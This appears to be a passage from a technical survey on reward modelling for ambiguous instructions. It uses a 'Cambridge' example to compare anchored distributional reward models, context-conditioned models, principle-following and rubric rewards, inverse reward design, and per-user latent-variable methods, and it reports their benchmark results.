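The bars are more useful for comparing instructions. The paper considers a single multiplier for the whole dataset, but annotators only compare responses to the same instruction, so the same algebra allows a different multiplier for each instruction. A model could double the means and standard deviations for all the Cambridge responses and halve those for all the limericks without changing any predicted choice. Preferences alone therefore cannot show which instruction divides people more, although the scales may not differ this much in practice if the network shares its weights across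 instructions. Bars that mean the same thing for every instruction would show which one divides people more.

A fixed scale also helps with reinforcement learning. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so an arbitrary scale makes the relative strength of that penalty arbitrary too.

### Results with anchor labels

The paper calls the labels for the two bars "anchors". In its main experiments, these labels come from three other models. One is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a standard reward model. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are language models that rate each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness, and a weighted sum combines the six ratings into one score. The bars are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so every response falls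 into the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter. Training combines the usual preference loss with a loss for predicting the right group.

The researchers trained models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a later human-labelled dataset called HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, which uses ten reward models in place of annotators. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models based on Llama 3.2 1B.

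| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

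Skywork anchors gave the best result on every dataset, though they tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on PersonalLLM. They beat the best model without anchors by 8.4 points on MultiPref but only 0.4 on PersonalLLM. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best anchored model led by 4.8 points on MultiPref (83.1% against 78.3%) and 0.6 on HelpSteer2 (88.8% against 88.2%).

The gains were mostly smaller on PPE-P, the test based on human preferences. With the 1B model, the best anchored version beat the best version without anchors by at most 1.2 points and tied it on two of the four datasets. With the 8B model, the lead was 0.4 points on MultiPref but 1.4 on HelpSteer2, where it was larger than on RewardBench.

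The researchers also trained 3B versions of the reward models on MultiPref and used them with a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. They scored the responses to 500 prompts with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B. In best-of-N sampling with up to 64 candidates, the anchored models selected higher-scoring responses than the others did. Ranking candidates by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, which penalises a wide spread, improved the results further. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the anchored models stayed stable, while the Gaussian model without anchors and the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels quickly deteriorated. But UltraRM gives each response a single score, so these tests don't show whether people with different readings got better answers.

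The experiments also don't show how much of the benefit comes from the fixed scale and how much from the extra teaching. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above the models in the table, and its anchors pass on some of what it has learned. The paper doesn't include a fair comparison, which would train a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels. The anchored models did more than copy their teachers, though, since the 8B models trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's anchors scored 83.1% and 87.6%, above its own 81.7%.

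### Whether anchor labels can carry disagreement

In theory, an anchor label records whether one randomly chosen person's score is above a threshold, so labels for a divisive response should vary from person to person. The paper's simulation generated labels this way, drawing each one from the response's true distribution of scores, and the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. It still beat the Gaussian model without anchors when 40% of the labels were wrong.

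The anchors for the real datasets do not vary in this way. Skywork gives each response one score, and the researchers set the DeepSeek models to answer without random variation. If Skywork's scores reflected only the English reading of "Cambridge", they might put A in the top group and B in the bottom one. Those labels would not show that 40% of people would do the reverse. Training on them would make the reward model certain about both guides, when it should predict a wide spread for each.

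Information about human disagreement can then come only from the preference labels, and the researchers removed every pair on which annotators had split evenly. Some of the predicted spread may also reflect how hard it is for a small model to predict Skywork's score from the text. The paper reports that anchors weakened a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations, and treats this as evidence that the model had separated quality from disagreement. But it doesn't compare the predicted spreads with how much annotators disagreed.

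Anchors from people could supply the missing information. If several annotators separately judged whether each Cambridge response cleared the bars at 0.25 and 0.75, about 60% would say A cleared both and 40% would say it cleared neither. Everyone would say C cleared only the lower bar. Such judgments would also distinguish the two populations in the proof of Theorem 3.4. With a bar at 2, half the annotators in one population would say the disputed response cleared it, and nobody in the other would.

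## Scoring a response under a stated reading

A context-conditioned reward model can take a stated reading as an input, written as a short context such as "The writer means the city in Massachusetts". It should then score each Cambridge response under that reading instead of giving it one score for both readings. Annotators who think of different cities no longer contradict one another, because their labels belong to different inputs.

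### Averaging over contexts

In the model that Pitis and colleagues use, a prompt x only partly specifies the user's intent. A context z is extra text that narrows down the possibilities. The contexts for a prompt must divide the possible intents into groups that don't overlap, as the two cities do. The value of a response y is then its average over the contexts:

u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z given x) × u((x, z), y).

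For response A, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the average given earlier, and C again comes first. A standard reward model merges the readings by the Borda count, but a developer with a separate score for each context can choose the aggregation rule. Pitis and colleagues use the mean because it satisfies axioms that they think an ideal annotator would follow.

Averaging scores from different contexts only makes sense if the scores share a scale, and annotators' choices between responses don't guarantee this even when every annotator states a reading. Developers can infer the size of differences in value from these choices if annotators make errors at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts, as Pitis and colleagues assume. If annotators rarely make errors, developers would also need ratings.

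### Two sources of error

A context-conditioned model can go wrong by misjudging the responses within a context or by misjudging how likely each context is. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two. Let Δ_z be the true difference in value between two responses in context z, and p_z the true probability of that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. The error in the overall difference is

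Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p_z Δ_z − Σ p̂_z Δ̂_z.

Adding and subtracting Σ p_z Δ̂_z gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p_z (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p_z − p̂_z) Δ̂_z.

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |p_z − p̂_z| |Δ̂_z|.

The left-hand sum is the error within contexts, and the right-hand sum is the error from guessing the contexts' probabilities.

For A and B in the Cambridge example, the true differences are 1 under the English reading and −1 under the American one, so the overall difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the model scores both guides perfectly but treats the two cities as equally likely, its estimate of the difference is 0, an error of 0.2. The bound is 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1, which is also 0.2. If the model also scored A at 0.9 instead of 1 under the English reading, its estimate would be −0.05, so B would rank above A. The error and the bound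 would both be 0.25, with 0.06 from scoring and 0.19 from the probabilities.

The bound can also overestimate the error. C beats an off-topic response by 0.7 under either reading, so guessing 50–50 between the readings causes no error, but the bound still allows for one of 0.14. With two contexts and accurate scores, the bound is exact when the readings favour different responses and too high when they favour the same one. Wrong probabilities therefore matter most for instructions that readers disagree about.

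If a system guesses a single context instead of a distribution, the second part of the bound becomes the gap between the predicted differences under the true and guessed contexts. When the writer means England and the system guesses Massachusetts, that gap is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest possible in this example.

Choosing how specific a context should be involves a trade-off between errors in guessing the context and errors in scoring responses under it. With no context, all the error comes from scoring. A context such as "The preferred response is A" makes scoring trivial, but guessing that context is as hard as writing the best response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the error shifts smoothly from scoring to guessing as contexts become more specific. They also suppose that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible responses, so annotators' time might be better spent describing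 contexts than ranking responses to ambiguous prompts.

### Preferences that reverse with the context

Stating a reading in the context helps only if the reward model uses that context. To test whether reward models do, Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset of over 20,000 items. The items come in pairs that share a prompt and two responses but have different contexts. Each context favours a different response, so a model that doesn't use the context does no better than chance.

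One prompt is for a five-paragraph essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers sales and the benefits to pizzerias. The dataset states each context both as a criterion and as a scenario. The two criteria are verified nutritional and historical facts, and the economic impact on the food industry. In the corresponding scenarios, a student is writing for a nutrition class or for a business competition. The scenarios are more like what a real user might leave out, because they imply what matters without stating it.

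GPT-4 Turbo produced nearly all of this material. It started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer, wrote two criteria and two responses for each, and rejected items in which the preference did not clearly reverse from one criterion to the other. It then wrote a scenario for each criterion and filtered the items again, which left 10,167 pairs of items for training and 1,000 for testing. Pitis and colleagues concede that the filtering made the test rather easy because it favoured clear cases.

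They also trained a context-conditioned model, starting from an existing reward model based on Mistral 7B. The context is part of the input text that precedes the response. About 20,000 of the training examples came from the new dataset and about 13,000 from ordinary preference data with generic contexts such as "Overall quality".

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
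| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after context training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People | – | 97% | 95% |

Every model scored close to 50% without context and far better with it. The trained 7B model scored higher than the researchers themselves, who judged 100 items of each kind, but the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-4 Turbo had a disadvantage, because it rated each response separately and the researchers broke ties at random. The trained model had learned from items made the same way as the test items. On Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset in which the system prompt supplies the context, training raised its accuracy only from 67.9% to 78.7%.

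The readings in the pizza example also overlap more than those in the Cambridge example. A single essay could cover both nutrition and economics, and either student could probably use parts of the other's essay. Someone visiting Cambridge, Massachusetts has little use for a guide to Cambridge, England. The dataset is therefore better evidence that a model can follow a stated emphasis than that it can handle readings that call for different tasks.

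### Contexts that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tested two contexts that should overturn a model's usual preferences. In one, they asked for nonsense responses and random ratings, so the model's ratings should match the dataset's labels half the time. In the other, they asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, so its ratings should mostly contradict the labels. The table shows agreement with the labels on Preference Bench, a dataset in which the better response is usually obvious.

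| Model | No context | Random ratings requested | Bad examples requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| The same model after context training | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

Llama 3 Instruct 8B preferred almost the same responses whether or not the context specified bad ones. Prometheus-2 did little better, although its developers trained it to judge responses by stated criteria. Context training helped greatly on this dataset. But on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the trained model still agreed with people's choices 51.8% of the time when the context specified bad examples.

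Few users would write such contexts, so the test measures attention to the context more than interpretation. A model that prefers A whatever the context will look accurate on every item where the stated city is the English one. Reversing the context is an easy way to detect this preference, which ordinary accuracy figures can hide.

### Later models that follow a written principle

These results come from 2024 models and mostly from data that GPT-4 wrote. Later work has widened the range of instructions a reward model can follow. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to rank responses by a stated principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. The model writes out its reasoning before giving scores. They tested it on 50 principles that were not in its training data, using 1,002 rankings, equivalent to almost 32,000 pairs.

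The trained model reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for its starting model, Qwen3-8B, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy dropped to 67.4% when Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing. A model could therefore get about two-thirds of the pairs right without being told the principle, compared with only half in the preference-reversal data. Four language models, including GPT-4.1, chose the correct answers by consensus, and people later checked them. GPT-4.1's role in choosing the answers may have raised its score.

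NVIDIA took its principles from people instead. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from written comments by more than 7,000 annotators. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no principles, such as "code readability: no". The reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, then learned to answer yes or no for a given prompt, response and principle. Its score is

log P(yes) − log P(no),

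so changing the principle changes the score without any retraining.

This model scored 91.6% on a test of 487 response pairs that people had labelled for qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 89.5% without receiving the principle. The gap is small, about ten pairs, presumably because the response that does better on one quality is usually better overall. The advantage was larger in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-32B with the Bradley-Terry model raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, from 44.0 to 47.5. Training it instead with a version of the principle-following model that reasons before answering raised the score to 55.6.

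Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had written a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. This is a problem for ambiguous instructions because, as with the cleaning of HelpSteer2, it can hide a minority reading. If only one of three annotators complains that response A describes the wrong city, the filter removes the complaint, although a context-conditioned model needs to learn from it.

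### Profiles and past choices as context

A user who never states a context may still reveal one through past choices. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five user profiles, such as one that favoured precise, practical answers and another that favoured stories and metaphors. GPT-4 Turbo then chose between responses as each user would, both on the preference-reversal test set and on small sets of training items. It tried to reconstruct each profile from 2 to 32 of the training choices, and the trained 7B model used the reconstructed profile as context to predict that user's choices on the test set.

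| Context given to the model | Average agreement with the user's choices |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The original profile | 80.3% |

Profiles inferred from two choices provided about 40% of the benefit of the original profile, and those inferred from 32 choices provided about 85%. For the user whose tastes differed most from the model's defaults, agreement rose from 31% to 76%. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from them, so all three steps reflect the same model's assumptions about users. Real people are probably less consistent than these simulated users.

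Later results on inferring preferences from choices are mixed. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave small reward models a user's past choices as pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected". When they swapped all the marks to describe a user with the opposite tastes, about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Written summaries of the user hardly helped either. On one dataset of simulated users, they raised the accuracy of a model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 49.9% to 51.8%.

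One reason may be that the models had learned very little about the users. With past choices as context, the same model got 97% of its training pairs right but only 53% of new ones. It may have learned to recognise users by the questions they had asked, which would not help with new questions. If so, most of its correct predictions on new pairs were lucky guesses, and there was no reason for them to change when the marks did.

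The remedy that Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose is to write the choices into a small part of the model's weights. For each past choice, the program makes the update

W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ,

where each k is the network's internal representation of a response, v points in a direction that raises the score, and η sets the size of the step. Responses similar to the chosen one then score higher, and responses similar to the rejected one score lower. Swapping the marks reverses the change exactly. With this method, 78% of correct predictions changed when the marks were swapped, and accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset rose to 75.4%.

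Larger models have followed reversed examples without such a change. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained 3B and 4B models with example choices in the input. With enough examples, the models chose the response that matched a reversed standard up to 89% of the time, even when that meant preferring harmful or dishonest responses. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because all the examples in a test illustrated one standard, such as safety, which is easier to infer than one person's mixture of tastes.

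Hong and colleagues also tested mixtures of original and reversed examples, varying the reversed share from none to all. They then measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed standard. Ideally, the two shares would match. With 64 examples, they differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. The model gives each response a utility score and a confidence score, and training penalises confidence that the examples don't justify. Without this penalty, the gap between the shares was larger.

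The test measures the share of pairs on which the model follows each standard, not its predicted probability for any one pair. A model could pass by following one standard with certainty for 60% of instructions and the other with certainty for the rest. If 60% of people mean one city and 40% the other, the model should predict that A beats B 60% of the time for the Cambridge instruction, but the test doesn't check that.

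A profile also describes a person, but the same person can mean different things by the same instruction on different occasions. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for assistants that remember users' preferences. Each test case combines the same request and stored preference with two different situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The user described earlier, who usually wants the English city but is about to travel to Boston, would be one such case.

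### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to one particular prompt. Rubrics have become a common way to score open-ended answers, and they can state a reading in more detail than a one-line context. Typically, a language model writes the criteria and gives each a weight w, and a second call to a language model decides whether the response meets each one (s = 1) or not (s = 0). The score is

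S = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single generic evaluator overlooks some qualities people care about. They ask a language model to write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model reads the prompt and a sample response, writes a few yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. They then pool the criteria and delete exact duplicates. The method needs no training or human labels.

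The table compares this method with a single evaluator that is also given a sample response. The same model writes the rubric and judges the answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B, one evaluator | Qwen2.5-3B, five roles | GPT-OSS-120B, one evaluator | GPT-OSS-120B, five roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| JudgeBench | 40.9% | 55.1% | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| PPE | 36.3% | 46.2% | 52.8% | 57.8% |

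Some of the improvement may come from having more criteria. JudgeBench offers only two responses, so a score of 40.9% is worse than guessing, probably because a short rubric often gives both responses the same score. But when Fu and colleagues ran the single evaluator five times and pooled its criteria, the 3B model reached only 43.9% on RewardBench 2 and 45.1% on JudgeBench, so the roles also seem to help. Asking a language model to merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones lowered accuracy on both benchmarks.

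The rubrics were also useful as rewards in reinforcement learning. A 3B model trained on 2,000 prompts with the five-role rubrics improved from 57.8 to 63.7 on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of language models' abilities, and from 25.6 to 32.1 on a set of difficult health questions. With the single evaluator's rubrics, it reached 62.0 and 28.7.

One example is the ambiguous question "What is huli?" The word is a Hawaiian verb meaning "to turn", and "huli huli" is a style of barbecue. The five-role rubric has criteria for acknowledging several meanings, indicating when clarification is needed, and expressing appropriate certainty. It favours an answer that lists the main meanings and asks where the user saw the word. The single evaluator's rubric gave that answer the same score as one with doubtful claims about mischief and trickery. Both rubrics included a criterion about multiple meanings, but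 the five-role rubric gave it a weight of 3 instead of 2 and added related criteria.

The roles also represent different judges, not different readings. An educator and a linguist might both assume that "Cambridge" means the English city, and the method doesn't require either of them to list alternatives. Even if they listed both cities, pooling their criteria would merge the readings again. If a rubric gives a weight of 3 to describing the English city and 2 to describing the American city, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, their correct average values. But C scores 1 instead of 0.7, because yes-or-no answers can't show that it treats each city only briefly. A developer would need a separate rubric for each city to keep the readings apart.

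Rubrics can also make judgments worse. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used criteria written from the prompt alone. Their method starts with eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the method splits that criterion into narrower ones. It then drops redundant criteria and those that favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.3%.

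Like the data cleaning at NVIDIA, this method could lose a minority reading. If all eight samples described the English city, none would lead to a criterion about the American one. If only the weaker model's response described the city in Massachusetts, the method could treat a criterion rewarding that reading as a mistake and drop it. JudgeBench would not reveal the loss, because each of its pairs has one objectively correct response.

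### Who supplies the contexts

The main objection to scoring by context is that someone has to list the contexts and estimate their probabilities, and most preference data include neither. Guessing them is hard. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess contexts for real Chatbot Arena conversations, their trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which response the person had preferred, but no deployed system would have that information.

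The probabilities of the readings may matter less than which readings are listed. In the Cambridge example, C has the highest average value whenever between 30% and 70% of people mean England. A developer who guessed 50–50 would misjudge the difference between A and B but still choose C. A rough estimate from a survey or users' follow-up messages would be enough here, unless the true share were close to 70%.

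Standard reward models also depend on contexts and probabilities, but nobody writes them down. They come from the annotators the developer hired and whatever they assumed. A team based entirely in the United States, like HelpSteer2's, may overstate the American reading, and the reward model's scores won't show it. Pitis and colleagues count explicit assumptions among the main benefits of their approach. A developer can read the context "The writer means the English city", notice that it is only one possibility, and add the other. A user can correct it in a few words. A single score or a wide distribution can't be corrected in a similar way.

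This is a good reply, but so far it rests mostly on how the method is designed. The experiments measured how well models score responses under a given context, not whether people notice and fix a wrong one. Correcting a context also has no effect if the model ignores it. Inspection works better for wrong contexts than for missing ones. If the list contains only the English city, a British developer may not notice that anything is missing.

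## Keeping several reward functions side by side

When nobody has written the readings down, a developer can still try to learn a separate reward function for each one. The Cambridge example needs two functions. One has a weight of 60% and gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0.7. The other has a weight of 40% and gives them 0, 1 and 0.7. Together, the functions show that when one city guide scores high, the other scores low, which is information that separate score distributions for each response lose.

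The hard part is telling whether the learned functions represent readings of one instruction, lasting differences between users, or accidents of training.

### A stated objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied robots whose designers write the reward function by hand. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths. She leaves out lava because she doesn't expect the robot to meet any. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive into lava.

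Their robot instead treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward given true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment).

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over possible true rewards:

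P(true reward given stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward given true reward) × P(true reward).

Normalising the first probability takes the most computation, because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward function the designer could have written.

Suppose Alice prefers either dirt or grass, and lava is either harmless or ruinous, which gives four equally likely true rewards. A route on the ground she prefers is worth 1 and a route on the other is worth 0. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over dirt or one that sends it over grass. If β is 2 and she prefers dirt, she writes the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If she prefers grass, she writes it 12% of the time. After the robot reads the dirt reward, its probability that Alice prefers dirt is 88%. But its probability that lava is ruinous is still 50%, whatever value her reward gives lava, because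 no route in her environment crossed lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to how listeners use context to work out what a speaker means. A Boston resident may write "Cambridge" without adding "Massachusetts" because friends have never needed it, so the omission is no evidence that the writer means Cambridge, England.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps, with no lava in training and about 5% lava in the test. The robot sampled reward functions from its distribution and chose a route that did well under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the given reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw measurements of each cell. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier's labels for the terrain. The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot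 of gold.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to plan with several reward functions. It could judge a whole route by the single worst reward function, or use whichever function was worst at each step. The second rule ignores how scores within a function are linked, yet it worked better. The researchers suspect that their small samples rarely included one function that was pessimistic about every kind of terrain. Keeping whole reward functions helps only if the sample includes the right ones.

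### Commands that leave something out

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to ambiguous language. In one example, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Its user says "Stay away" without saying from what, and also demonstrates a route. Many reward functions fit either the instruction or the demonstration, but fewer fit both.

GPT-5 receives the command, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It writes one or more clearer commands that would explain why the user didn't take the shortest path, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks which of 19 measurements, such as the laptop's position, are relevant to the clearer command. The reward model takes the command as an input, and training penalises it if adding noise to an irrelevant measurement changes its score.

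In simulation, the clarified commands included the right one 76.4% of the time. GPT-4o was right about 53% of the measurements it marked as relevant when given the original ambiguous commands, 71% when given the clarified ones and 79% when given commands that were clear from the start. The win rate is how often a reward model picks the better of two routes. On new preferences, the full method's average win rate was 21.4% higher than that of a model trained on the ambiguous commands without GPT-4o's relevance marks. Hwang and colleagues also ran a successful test on a real robot arm, but it used the models from their experiment on clear commands.

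This method mostly settles on one reading. GPT-5 wrote only 1.12 candidates per command on average, so the correct reading was missing in nearly a quarter of cases. When there were several candidates, the program used them all as training examples without assigning probabilities. The results are good evidence that a second source of information, here a demonstration, can resolve an ambiguity, but a person who types "Write a short guide to Cambridge" doesn't provide one.

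### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a person's other choices as the second source. Their reward model has an extra input z, a short list of numbers that represents the user. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B given z) = logistic(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

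Each value of z gives a complete reward function. Nobody labels z. Instead, a network called an encoder reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a normal distribution over z. Training maximises

average log P(the user's choices given z) − β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ standard normal distribution),

where the second term discourages the encoder from storing more about the user than it needs. The training data must include several choices from each person, but no description of the person.

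The table shows how often different models predicted simulated users' choices. In Pets, two users disagree only about how to rank their middle two animals, and the table covers the pairs they disagree on. In UF-P-2, one user chooses by helpfulness and the other by honesty, both as scored by GPT-4. UF-P-4 adds one user who chooses by truthfulness and another who chooses by how well a response follows instructions.

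| Data and language model | Bradley-Terry | Distributional | With hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UF-P-2, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

The gains are large partly because Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed. If two equally common types of user always choose opposite responses, a single score can predict at most half of their choices. Poddar and colleagues note that large datasets of real people with diverse opinions did not yet exist.

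The hidden variable can also stop distinguishing between users. Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the experiment in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using newer models and their own versions of the datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden-variable model reached 62.7% on UF-P-2 and 57.1% on UF-P-4, compared with 62.6% and 57.4% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On UF-P-4, the encoder had begun to give every user the same z, a failure known as posterior collapse.

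They describe two ways to detect it. The first is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's examples and see whether z changes. The second is to count how many of the numbers in z vary between users. On UF-P-4, none varied in any of the six settings tested. On UF-P-2, about 91% varied in the run that scored 62.7%, yet accuracy was no better than without z, so z can differ between users and still contribute almost nothing to predicting their choices.

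As a remedy, Kim and Kim train the encoder to give opposite values of z to users with opposite choices, and they make other changes to the network. Accuracy rose to 63.7% on UF-P-2 and 62.2% on UF-P-4. This approach happens to suit the Cambridge example, because reversing the English reading's order (A, C, B) gives the American reading's order (B, C, A). It would work less well if some people meant Cambridge, Ontario, because the three readings could not all be opposites of one another.

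Separate reward functions may also use different scales. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced scores of very different sizes, which interfered with reinforcement learning. They replaced each score with the average probability that the response beats others under the same z. This works for serving one user at a time, which was their aim, but it is a Borda count within each reading. If choices are error-free, A, C and B get 1, 0.5 and 0 under the English reading and 0, 0.5 and 1 under the American one. Averaging over the 60–40 split gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so A ranks above C, as it does in a standard reward model.

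### A hidden variable for the intent

Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, use the hidden variable for the intent behind a prompt instead of the user. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. A response's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. With I for the intent and x for the prompt, training uses the bound

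log P(A preferred to B given x) ≥ average over I of log logistic(β(r(x, A, I) − r(x, B, I))) − KL(q(I given x) ‖ p(I)),

where q is the predicted distribution of intents for that prompt, p is the distribution assumed beforehand, and the average is over q. The method also rewards responses for being similar to the predicted intent.

The system splits the prompt into smaller questions, retrieves related text from Wikipedia and checks it for errors. A classifier trained on labelled intents then predicts the intent. One example asks which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's liver disease, where the name is meant to suggest a cultural background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong or biased guess about intent could reinforce stereotypes.

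On Real-Pref, Wang and colleagues' own benchmark of cultural and community preferences, GPT-2 Large had a win rate of 68.1% with their method, 58.6% with DPO, and 61.8% with GDPO, an earlier method that predicts which beliefs people hold. Pythia 2.8B had win rates of 41.6% with their method, 31.9% with DPO, and 38.9% with GDPO. The paper's headline gain of 24.8 points is over GPT-2 Large before any preference training. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the same average intent for every prompt, its win rate fell to 58.4%, about the same as with DPO, so predicting the intent separately for each prompt seems to matter.

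The intents came from labels, so this is not evidence that a model can discover readings by itself. The bound also has a weakness when annotators read one prompt differently, because q depends on the prompt and not on the annotator's choice. Suppose 60% choose A over B. If the scores can take any value, the average log-probability is highest when β times the score gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41, under both the English and the American intent. The model would then learn the same merged preference for both. To separate the readings, it would have to attribute choices of A mainly to the English intent and choices of B mainly to the American one. An encoder that takes choices as input, like the one Poddar and colleagues use, can in principle do this.

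### Functions that satisfy different choices

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, argue that predicting a separate distribution for each response loses the annotator's identity. They are concerned with multi-step tasks, where the same hidden context affects every step.

Suppose a travel assistant gets a request that could refer to a city in England or one in America, and 60% of people mean the English city. It writes a city guide and then a list of hotels, each worth 1 if it covers the city the person meant and 0 if it doesn't. If both cover the English city, the total is 2 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.96. If the guide covers the English city and the hotels are in the American one, the total is 1 for everyone and its variance is 0. A model that treats the two scores as independent predicts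 a variance of 0.48 in both cases.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this is not a problem when a language model gives a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. The link still matters when a system offers two responses, as in the earlier comparison of three populations.

Their method looks for Pareto-optimal reward functions, which here means that each function correctly ranks some pair that none of the others ranks correctly. They prove that if choices contain no errors, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's choices. The program starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded choices in random order. It discards the candidates that get the first choice wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on, skipping any choice that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. The survivor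 goes into the next generation. After doing this many times with new orderings, the program makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process.

The proof doesn't show that every function found this way belongs to a real group. In the Cambridge example, the program might first use a choice of A over B by someone who means England, then a choice of C over A by someone who means Massachusetts. The surviving order would be C, A, B, which nobody holds. If the candidates included all six possible orders and the data had many choices for each pair, only about 36% of survivors would match one of the two real readings. A reward model that shares its weights across thousands of instructions would be less able to form such mixtures, but the selection rule doesn't prevent them.

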